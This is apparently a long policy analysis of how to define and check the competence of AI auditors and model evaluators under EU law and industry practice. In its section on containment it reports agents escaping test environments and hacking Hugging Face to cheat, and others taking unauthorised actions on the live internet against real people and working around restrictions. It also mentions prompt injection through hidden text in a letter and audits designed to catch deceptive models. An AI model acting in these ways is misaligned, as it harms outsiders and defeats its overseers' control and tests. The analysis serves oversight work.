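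The same auditor would have more trouble in a bank. The hospital usually finds out who had a heart attack, whichever queue the patient was in, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, so the auditor can't calculate the same error rate and needs another method. Even in the hospital, it helps to know that women with heart attacks have symptoms other than chest pain more often than men do, because that suggests which letters the software misreads.

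The product matters less when the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone who uses it. A model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus is about as dangerous in a homework app as in a search engine. An evaluator has to know which steps of the laboratory work are hard, because an answer that explains why an experiment failed may help much more than one that repeats a textbook. The kind of harm is therefore a natural way to divide the evaluation of general-purpose models, which have no single product for a code to name.

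### The Code of Practice: expertise in a particular risk

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. One part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

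Signatories must examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also consider discrimination when they look for risks beyond these four.

Every evaluation team, whether it belongs to the company or not, must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code gives three alternative signs that people have this expertise or knowledge:

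- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk which is published and peer-reviewed, or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

A PhD in virology is no evidence that its holder can test a language model, so assurance of that ability has to come mostly from the requirement to combine skills. Having designed a widely used test is much better evidence, but few people have done so.

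Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, along with skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The expertise requirement applies to each risk separately, so a group that qualifies for cyberattacks doesn't automatically qualify for biology. This scopes competence by harm, but there are no codes or designating authority, and the company that built the model decides whether an evaluator is good enough to test it.

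The company must then give the evaluators what they need, including enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These provisions affect how deep an assessment can go, since the same experts would learn much less from three days with the public chatbot. But they are duties of the company and don't limit which evaluators may attempt a deep assessment.

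A company can skip external evaluation in two cases, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The company must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and it must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk.

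The other case is when the company can't find anyone qualified. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Perversely, stricter standards for evaluators make this exemption easier to use, because the company can more easily report that nobody suitable applied.

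### Platform audits: expertise in risk management

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, is vaguer about the expertise auditors need. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the platform's own assessment of "systemic risks", including illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children.

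Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires auditors to have "proven expertise in the area of risk management, technical competence and capabilities". They must also be independent and objective. They can't sell the platform other services for a year before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

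The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform itself to check an auditor's expertise before hiring the auditor. According to the recitals, the expertise should cover the societal risks and the platform's algorithms, and an auditor can prove it with practical experience, research or earlier audits. Several organisations can meet the requirement jointly, provided each is independent. A platform could therefore hire an accounting firm together with human rights specialists and engineers who understand recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

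The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the platforms' first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X hired FTI Consulting instead, and Wikipedia hired the AI specialist Holistic AI. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) questions whether the accounting firms had the expertise to judge content moderation, and finds little evidence that they tested much beyond what the platforms gave them.

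*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule it examines bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Facebook's auditors accepted the ages that users had stated. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated the sorting of minors and adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked the evidence to tell whether the controls on its recommender systems had worked throughout the year, and TikTok received a worse result because of this. The confidential versions of the reports may describe more testing.

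In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on how the platform's algorithms were designed, operated or monitored. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar disclaimers in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked whether the platform had followed a risk assessment procedure and seldom checked whether the assessment's conclusions were right.

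Incompetence may not explain all of this. A firm that gives no opinion on an algorithm may have no engineers who understand it, or its lawyers may fear being sued. Auditors gave four platforms no conclusion on their main systemic risk duties because the Commission was already investigating them. They were following a policy of their industry group, which better engineers wouldn't have changed.

The case of X also points to incentives. FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. X rejected its recommendations and hired BDO for the next round, and BDO withheld judgement wherever the Commission was investigating. FTI wasn't strict about everything, though. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant on giving researchers access to data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings.

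In the second round of audits, positive results rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors. Compact (2026) reports that 19 platforms still received a negative overall opinion, which is compatible with these figures because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platforms may have improved, but the number of negative results would also fall if a platform replaced a critical auditor with one that withholds its conclusions.

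"Risk management" is probably too broad a scope. A firm can know how a bank should document its risks without knowing how a recommender system affects teenagers. The Code of Practice is better on this point because it requires expertise in the particular harm. But in both regimes the audited company chooses its auditor and judges the auditor's expertise, and changing how scope is defined can't make that judgement impartial.

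### Depth as the strength of an attacker

Cybersecurity has a more developed way of scoping auditors by depth of assessment. The EU's EUCC certification scheme is based on Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory tests the product, and a certification body issues the certificate at one of two levels, "substantial" or "high".

The levels depend on how strong an attacker the laboratory has to imitate. Common Criteria grades the attacker's strength by "attack potential", which combines the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge an attack would require.

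| EUCC level | Grade of vulnerability analysis | Attack potential | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 and 2 | Basic | Accreditation |
| High | 3 | Enhanced-basic | Accreditation and authorisation |
| High | 4 | Moderate | Accreditation and authorisation |
| High | 5 | High | Accreditation and authorisation |

For the high level, the national cybersecurity authority must also authorise the laboratory. The laboratory has to show that it can test products against state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

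The authorisation covers the type of product as well as the depth of assessment. EUCC has two technical domains, one for smart cards and similar devices and the other for hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. A laboratory that works in either domain needs specific competence in it. For example, an attacker may extract the key from a smart card by measuring how much power the chip draws while it calculates, or disturb the chip with a laser. Experts in attacking web servers may be just as skilled, but they would lack the equipment and practice to test for such attacks. Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only for products in one of these domains or in a category with a recognised set of security requirements.

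AI auditing could copy the two levels more easily than the requirements behind them. "High" has a definite meaning for a smart card because laboratories and authorities have spent many years agreeing on which attacks to try and how to rate them. Evaluators of AI agents have no comparable agreement, so an authority that adopted the two levels now would struggle to specify what a laboratory must do to qualify for the higher one.

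### AVERI's four assurance levels

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. Brundage calls AVERI a think tank in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, would do the audits.

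*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits ultimately assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration and access | Who audits | What can escape the audit | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal information | One evaluator or a small team | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
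| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Accredited evaluators, with a lead auditor and specialist subcontractors | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Several accredited auditors, whose own work an oversight body can inspect | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
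| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, its authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

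At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. That check would catch an AI company that did what the breast implant maker PIP did, which was to show auditors a different product from the one it sold. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for cases where the auditor can't assume the company is honest.

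The demands on the auditor rise with each level, but many of them concern independence. AAL-1 requires standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. AAL-3 bars the audited company from paying the auditor. These protections are sensible, and the platform audits show why they matter, but they don't improve an auditor's knowledge of biology. A team with years of access and no biologist could be extremely thorough and still miss the dangerous answer.

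Brundage and colleagues address this by proposing an accreditation scheme with both tiers and specialty endorsements, for example in biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). An auditor might be accredited at a high tier but endorsed only for cybersecurity. The scheme would combine depth of assessment with kind of harm, much as EUCC combines depth with technical domains. Some of the many contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain business from the proposal. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

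### Unnamed harms, unknown levels and scarce auditors

A list of harms contains only those that somebody has thought of. In 2020, few people listing the harms of chatbots would have included users' emotional dependence on them. The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to look beyond the four named risks, at risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For a new field, the Code also accepts experience from a neighbouring one, because nobody can have three years' experience with a harm that was only recently noticed.

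But a duty to look doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company is looking. If each evaluator may examine only one kind of harm, a tester hired to study cyberattacks has little reason to report that the model flatters unhappy users. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry as they go and to do some testing without a fixed plan. The best arrangement is probably a lead auditor who may examine any harm and calls in specialists. That answers the objection, but it also means that competence can't be scoped by kind of harm alone. Product codes have gaps too, but a manufacturer usually knows what its product is before selling it, while a harm may become apparent only after millions of people have used the system.

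Scoping by depth has a different problem, because an authority needs to know how dangerous a system is before it can say which auditors may assess it, and the assessment is supposed to reveal that danger. Medical device law avoids this problem by basing a device's class mainly on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer states in advance. The same approach could work for AI if the starting level depended on facts anyone can check early on, such as what the system decides and whether it can act without confirmation.

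The auditor can then revise the level. The rules for platform audits already work somewhat like this. Before testing anything, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty, and it must update the estimate if new evidence affects it. The Code likewise lets companies run light tests at set points during development and test more thoroughly when the results warrant it.

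This works only if the auditor doing the basic assessment can recognise a dangerous system. Suppose 10 of 100 systems could do serious harm, and auditors authorised for basic assessments recognise seven of them. The other three never reach an auditor who could have found the problem. A basic auditor would also lose the client if it declared a system too dangerous for its own authorisation. It would be safer for a public authority, or an auditor with the higher authorisation and no stake in the job, to set the starting level of assessment.

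The scarcity objection depends partly on how many teams are needed. Suppose 15 companies each release three models a year that need external evaluation for all four of the Code's named risks. That makes 45 evaluations per risk. If each evaluation takes 20 business days, a team working 220 days a year can do 11, so each risk needs five teams and the four risks together need 20. More would be needed if several companies released models in the same month, but 20 specialist teams is a manageable number.

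Independence requirements may limit the number of auditors more than a shortage of skills does. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor needs at least seven. If 15 AI companies each hired two auditors, the 30 engagements would support only four firms that did no other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other work. They also propose recruiting academic researchers and letting specialists without accreditation do limited parts of an audit. Teams ease the shortage of skills, as they do at notified bodies, but each additional organisation brings possible conflicts of interest.

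### The triage software under both kinds of scope

None of the Code's four named risks describes what is most likely to go wrong with the hospital triage software. The developer of the underlying model may have had it tested for whether it helps people make biological weapons, but the hospital would learn almost nothing about missed bleeds from the results. Scoping by harm would require separate categories for this software, perhaps delayed treatment, unequal treatment, unsafe bookings and security. Security would cover a referral letter with hidden text that instructs the model to rank the patient first.

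Some faults fall between these categories. Suppose urgent patients whose letters mention an interpreter wait eight hours on average, while the other nine in ten wait two. An auditor who examines delays might accept the overall average of 2.6 hours. An auditor who examines discrimination would find the gap but might not know that a patient with a small bleed can die in the additional six hours, so the two would have to plan their tests together.

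Under scoping by depth, the starting level would depend on what the software does. If it only suggests an order and a nurse confirms each place in the queue, a moderate level might be enough. The version that books tests by itself should start higher. The level could also change during the audit, for example if the provider's documents describe careful human oversight but the hospital's records show that nurses accept the suggested order 98 times out of 100. The nurses may agree because the software is right, or because they have stopped checking. An auditor authorised only to read documents would never see those records.

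AVERI's levels fit this product poorly, because they rise with the auditor's ability to catch a company that is lying. The triage company may be honest but unaware that its software misreads certain letters. Testing another 5,000 letters would probably reveal more than an unannounced inspection.

The deepest assessment may not be possible. The triage company probably can't see the internals of the language model, and its written agreement with the model's developer doesn't have to give an auditor full access. A notified body with the highest authorisation might therefore have to test the model from the outside, by sending it letters and studying the rankings, as a body with a much lower authorisation would.

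## What general-purpose models and agents demand of an evaluator

EU product law starts from what a provider says its system is for. The evaluator of a general-purpose model has no comparable starting point.

### Systems without a settled purpose

A developer can describe its model as an assistant for writing, analysis and programming, which rules out few uses. Evaluators also look for abilities that the developer never meant to sell, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. No product is intended to provide such abilities, so a product code can't show who is able to test for them.

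An agent with a narrow purpose may still be able to do things its provider didn't intend. Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to its calendar, its email and a web browser, and asks it to shorten the waiting list. The agent might move appointments, write to patients or fill in a form on another hospital's website. The provider may have intended it only to move appointments, but the agent's permissions allow all three actions. An evaluator who tested only the intended use would miss the other two.

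Evaluators also have to decide whether they are testing a model or a whole agent. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions and tools, handles errors and determines when the agent stops. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), evaluators comparing models should put them all in the same or closely matched scaffolds, while those comparing finished agents can let each keep its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that government testing institutes agree that they need to test whole systems but haven't settled how.

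A stated purpose still helps the evaluator of a finished product. If a company sells an agent only for booking hospital tests, the evaluator knows which mistakes matter most. But an application-based scope for the general-purpose model underneath would have to include every product code or none.

### How much the result depends on the evaluator

Several governments and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In its first joint exercise, members tested a model on two software platforms and compared how their methods affected the results. In the third exercise, in 2025, they tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

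The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two openly available models, which the report calls E and F. In each task, the agent had to solve a security puzzle to find hidden text. The standard set-up gave it ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The teams then varied these and other settings.

Most of the changes had little effect, which the participants hadn't entirely expected. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference. Removing one tool didn't either, because the agents worked around it. Agents without the Python tool, for example, started Python from the command line, though this used far more tokens. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes.

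Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance. That model is E in the detailed results but F in the list of key findings. An evaluator who read only the key findings would have adjusted the wrong model.

Other studies found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares one model's scores in different scaffolds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the results of giving agents much larger token budgets. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares leading models with a program that follows fixed rules, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents fetch data from an unreliable online service.

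| What changed | Test | One result | The other result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks | 45.9% in a standard scaffold | 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Token budget | Leading models on cybersecurity tasks | Tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | Tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens | AISI |
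| Language model | Fetching data | 97.5 points with leading models | 96.8 points with fixed rules and no language model | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |

The task lengths in the second row show how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes four times out of five. In the third row, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, which left the model little to do. The scoring program checked the form of the answer but not whether the data were right. A client who saw only the ranking would have thought the models were excellent at the job.

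An evaluator can't solve the problem by choosing the highest settings. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that a higher reasoning effort setting, which lets a model think longer before it acts, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

The two findings on token budgets are probably consistent, because the joint exercise doubled the budget for two weaker models, while AISI later multiplied it by twenty for the best ones. AISI also found that newer models make better use of extra tokens. An evaluator who concluded from the 2025 exercise that 2.5 million tokens were enough would have underestimated the length of the tasks the later models could complete by a factor of about seven.

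These studies changed settings that an evaluator has to choose, so they show how much a poor choice can distort a result. None of them gave several evaluators the same model and brief and compared their reports, so they don't measure how often real evaluators choose poorly.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators call this skill "elicitation". They adjust the instructions, tools and budget until the model performs as well as they can make it, because a low score might otherwise reflect only a clumsy test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a rough starting point: explore with two to five tasks, use 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the set-up, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator who adjusts the set-up on the tasks used for the final score may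 only find instructions that happen to suit those tasks.

This caution leaves fewer tasks for the final score. An evaluator who starts with 100 tasks might have 22 left. If the model solves half of those, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so the evaluator may need a larger set of tasks to draw a useful conclusion.

Elicitation also costs money. Suppose an evaluator has 80 tasks, allows ten attempts at each and pays $2 per million tokens. The test would cost at most $4,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to $80,000 with a limit of 50 million. AISI found that about 8% of its narrower cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so a test with the lower limit would have missed those successes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on two simulated networks, found no budget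 at which performance levelled off.

Evaluators need to interpret even a score that stops rising as the model gets more compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the extra compute may not help with the task, or the test's rules may prevent the model from using it. For example, the scaffold might end each attempt after 50 steps, however many tokens remain.

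Scoping by technique would best capture skill at elicitation, which depends on knowing how language models respond to their set-up. Scoping by depth could add a requirement that the evaluator be able to pay for a large test. A product code would reveal very little about the evaluator's elicitation skill or budget.

### Subject knowledge and statistics

An evaluator needs to understand the hazard before writing any tasks. In the fraud and privacy tests, the institutes had trouble agreeing on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Someone who works with medical records would first ask whether that doctor is treating the patient. Knowing to ask this requires knowledge of an application, whereas judging which steps of a cyberattack are difficult requires knowledge of a kind of harm.

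Evaluators also need subject knowledge to decide how to spend their budgets. More tokens didn't help any model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. An agent can't check a medical answer this way, so an evaluator might do better to spend money on doctors who can read the answers than on more computing.

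The network's guide excludes both expert judgement of professional tasks and studies of whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm. An evaluator could therefore follow the guide perfectly and still be unable to assess a biological risk. Scoping competence by kind of harm would cover this gap, with product codes added where the danger depends on the setting.

Statistics is harder to place. The fraud and privacy tests used 156 tasks per model and language, each run once. If an agent behaves safely in 40% of the tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. A difference of two points between languages, or about three tasks, is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is safer in one language than the other.

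The evaluator also has to choose how to score repeated attempts. On the easier set of security puzzles, model E solved 39 of 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and model F did so on 45. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. The 97% is the relevant measure if an attacker can keep trying, but a hospital that needs each booking to be right the first time should be given the 30%. The evaluator has to pick the measure that suits the harm and explain the choice.

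No technique, product or harm code would show that somebody is competent in statistics, so it makes more sense to require that competence of every evaluator, whatever its scope.

### Realistic tasks and long records

Evaluators usually have to build the environment in which an agent acts. In the fraud and privacy tests, the institutes wrote simulated tools so that the agents couldn't affect anyone outside the test. One tool imitated a search of GitHub, a website for sharing software, but returned errors when agents used GitHub's ordinary search terms. Other agents noticed the simulation. One invented personal details for a fake government application and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly, so it is unclear what it would have done with a real form.

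Small mistakes in a test can make an agent look less able than it is. One security puzzle's instructions were to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. The trouble didn't necessarily cause every failure, because the agents could have solved these tasks in other ways, but Seah and colleagues warn that the success rates may be too low.

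Building simulated test environments requires knowledge of both the technique and the application. A software engineer can make a simulated hospital booking system return an error message, and someone who has worked in a hospital knows that the real system sometimes returns the error after making the booking.

The evaluator then has to read what the agent did. In the standard set-up of the security tests, failed attempts averaged 133 messages, against 28 for successful ones. Three hundred failed attempts of that length would contain about 40,000 messages. The reading is worth the effort because two failures can have very different causes. Model E often got stuck, repeating nearly identical reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts. Model F rarely did this, but it gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. Different instructions might get model F to continue, whereas model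 E was already continuing without making progress.

Evaluators use other language models to help them judge how agents behave. For the fraud and privacy tests, the institutes compared two of these judges with human readers. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one judge disagreed with the humans about whether an agent had behaved safely in about 23% of cases, and the other in about 28%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were more lenient than the human readers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so an evaluator can't correct for their bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

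Human readers also sometimes disagreed with each other, and the comparison used older models. But it suggests that an evaluator who relies on automated judges must at least check a sample by hand in each language. Someone who can follow such records is most likely to be found under AIH 0401, the EU's technology code for agents. Recognising a harmful step in them also requires knowledge of the harm.

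### Containing the agent during a test

A poor evaluation of an agent can harm people while it is still running. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

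If every run had the same risk of a problem, about 8%, a five-run trial would have had a 65% chance of showing nothing wrong, so a short trial can't replace watching the real test.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work.

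Other organisations had similar trouble. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

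These are three of the most experienced testers of AI agents, so inexperience doesn't explain the incidents. They show that containment is a separate skill, which an evaluator can lack while being very good at elicitation. The two skills also conflict. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. In the 2025 joint exercise, one agent failed a puzzle because it couldn't download a file that was freely available online. A skilled evaluator would put a copy of the file inside the test environment, but nobody can copy everything an agent might look for.

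A code for agents might cover containment if the authority granting the code asked about it. Scoping by depth would cover it more reliably, with a special requirement for tests that use the live internet or switch off a model's safeguards. Under a scope by kind of harm, an expert in cyberattacks would qualify without any experience of containment.

### How AI companies choose their evaluators

AI companies currently decide for themselves who has these skills. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

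Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits their access better than the way they were appointed, since bank examiners work for a public authority that the bank didn't choose.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Transluce develops tools for studying models' behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Each of the four has agreed a scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

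These specialities correspond to methods and behaviours more than to products, as one would expect for general-purpose models. Neither company's arrangement uses a public scope code, so an outsider can't look up whether another organisation would have been qualified for the same work. The EU's Code of Practice has criteria for an evaluator's expertise but also leaves the company to apply them.

Private selection has advantages because the company knows its own system and can change an evaluator's scope without waiting years for an authority. But the company may prefer evaluators who cause it little trouble. METR works with both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about both.

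### When the AI Office must arrange the assessment

Public scope codes are relevant to one AI Act provision on general-purpose models. Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

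The article applies only if the system needs an outside assessment. The Act excludes regulated products built on a company's own model and lets most other providers assess themselves, so that part of the rule mainly affects biometric systems. The part about platforms doesn't exclude regulated products, so a diagnostic app built into a very large platform might, on a literal reading, also fall to the AI Office.

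The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies designated under the AI Act, which act on its behalf. It can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The provider pays the body directly. Providers ordinarily choose their own notified body, but here the Commission appears to choose, which would remove one source of pressure on the body to be lenient. The body would need both a biometric code, such as AIB 0203 for emotion recognition, and AIH 0301, the code for generative AI.

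BSI commented on an earlier draft under which the Commission "may entrust" the work to notified bodies. It wanted their involvement to be a fixed part of the system, and the final text makes it one by replacing "may" with "shall". BSI could gain work from this change.

Article 75(1e) leaves most of BSI's other points open. BSI had asked whether notified bodies would carry out full assessments, run particular tests or only advise. The article refers to "tests or assessments", which makes a purely advisory role unlikely, but it doesn't specify when tests alone would be enough. BSI also asked whether a positive result would lead to a certificate or to the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The article requires the assessment to verify that the system may go on the market, but it doesn't specify which document proves this. It also leaves open how the assessment relates to the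 ordinary procedure in Article 43 and how the Commission should choose among several qualified bodies.

That last gap matters for scope because two bodies could hold the same codes even if only one had ever tested a voice-based system. Without criteria for the choice, a provider couldn't tell whether the Commission had looked beyond the codes.

BSI doubted that the AI Office had enough people for the task. The obligation to use notified bodies relieves the office of much of the testing, and under the amended Act it is to receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. According to Stan, the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before the office gained the power to evaluate models and fine their developers. The same staff also have to oversee the most advanced general-purpose models.

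The AI Office has some direct experience from its work on cybersecurity tests, which the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes. It will need that experience to notice when a notified body has done poor work.

### What carries over from medical devices

The medical device codes describe a product in several dimensions, an approach that suits model evaluation with changes to the dimensions. The kind of harm could replace the intended purpose. A technique code would still be useful, and a test could get a code for live internet access, much as a sterile device gets one for sterility. Someone who wanted to know whether an agent can carry out cyberattacks online would then look for an evaluator with codes for cyberattacks, generative models, agents and live internet access. A security firm that had never contained an agent would lack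 the code for live internet access.

The rule that each device gets exactly one purpose code should not carry over to AI models, because one model can pose several dangers. The EU's list for AI auditors has no codes for kinds of harm. The Commission can add codes, categories and types of AI system to the list, but a kind of harm is none of these in the ordinary sense, so adding codes for harms might require new legislation.

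Covering the required competence with a team carries over best. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes divided the work among people who ran the tests, people who read the records and native speakers of nine languages. It would be unreasonable to expect one reviewer to do all of this. As at notified bodies, the weak point is the exchange between specialists. A biologist who reads a useless answer may conclude that the model can't answer questions on the subject, when an engineer could see that the scaffold cut the answer off halfway. Device rules require final reviewers who together hold every code in the project. Evaluators would benefit from a similar arrangement, provided the final reviewers read some of the original records and not just the specialists' summaries.

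The rules on individual qualification need more change. A record of what each person may do, with the evidence for it, would be as useful for an evaluator as for a notified body. But device law also requires years of experience, whose value depends on the skill. A virologist's ten years in a laboratory remain relevant when a new model comes out, whereas two years of testing agents would include much work with weaker models and with budgets that later proved too small. Someone who has tested five agents in the past six months probably knows more about current ones than someone who tested five in the two years before that. It would make sense to keep minimum periods for subject knowledge and to ask for recent work in elicitation and agent testing.

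Designation before work begins is the hardest feature to transfer. Medical device bodies waited an average of 1,041 days for designation, while the Code of Practice describes 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. By the time an authority had approved an evaluator for one generation of agents, developers would have replaced those agents several times. For most tests, an authority could instead let evaluators begin and examine samples of their work later.

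Yet in one respect the case for prior approval is stronger here than in medicine. If a notified body misreads the file on a hip implant, others may still catch the error before many patients receive the implant, whereas an evaluator that loses control of an agent can harm outsiders within hours. An authority could therefore require advance approval only for tests with live internet access or disabled safeguards, and check only the evaluator's containment. One approval could cover many tests. AISI might well have passed this check before July 2026, so the approval should also require someone to watch each test and be able to stop it.

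## Checking competence and keeping scopes current

A scope code shows that an authority was once satisfied with a body's staff and procedures, but not how many faults those staff find or whether they still work there. Someone has to check competence directly and keep the codes and the evidence behind them up to date.

### File reviews, interviews, witnessed audits and proficiency tests

In a file review, an assessor from the authority or accreditation body picks some of an auditor's finished assessments and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For the hospital triage software, the assessor might ask why the auditor accepted a test set with only 12 scans from older machines. File reviews are cheap and based on work the auditor has actually done. But an assessor who only reads the file will probably miss any fault the auditor missed, because the file contains no trace of it.

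Interviews test how people reason. The assessor might tell a reviewer that the underlying model's developer released an update last week, and ask which tests to rerun. A good answer would include the rewording tests and the bookings. But some people can explain a test well and still carry it out badly.

In a witnessed audit, the assessor accompanies the auditor to a client and watches without helping. At the triage company, the assessor would see whether the auditor asks for the test results from the last model update or accepts a written policy that staff test every update. But people take more care when someone is watching, and one visit covers only one client.

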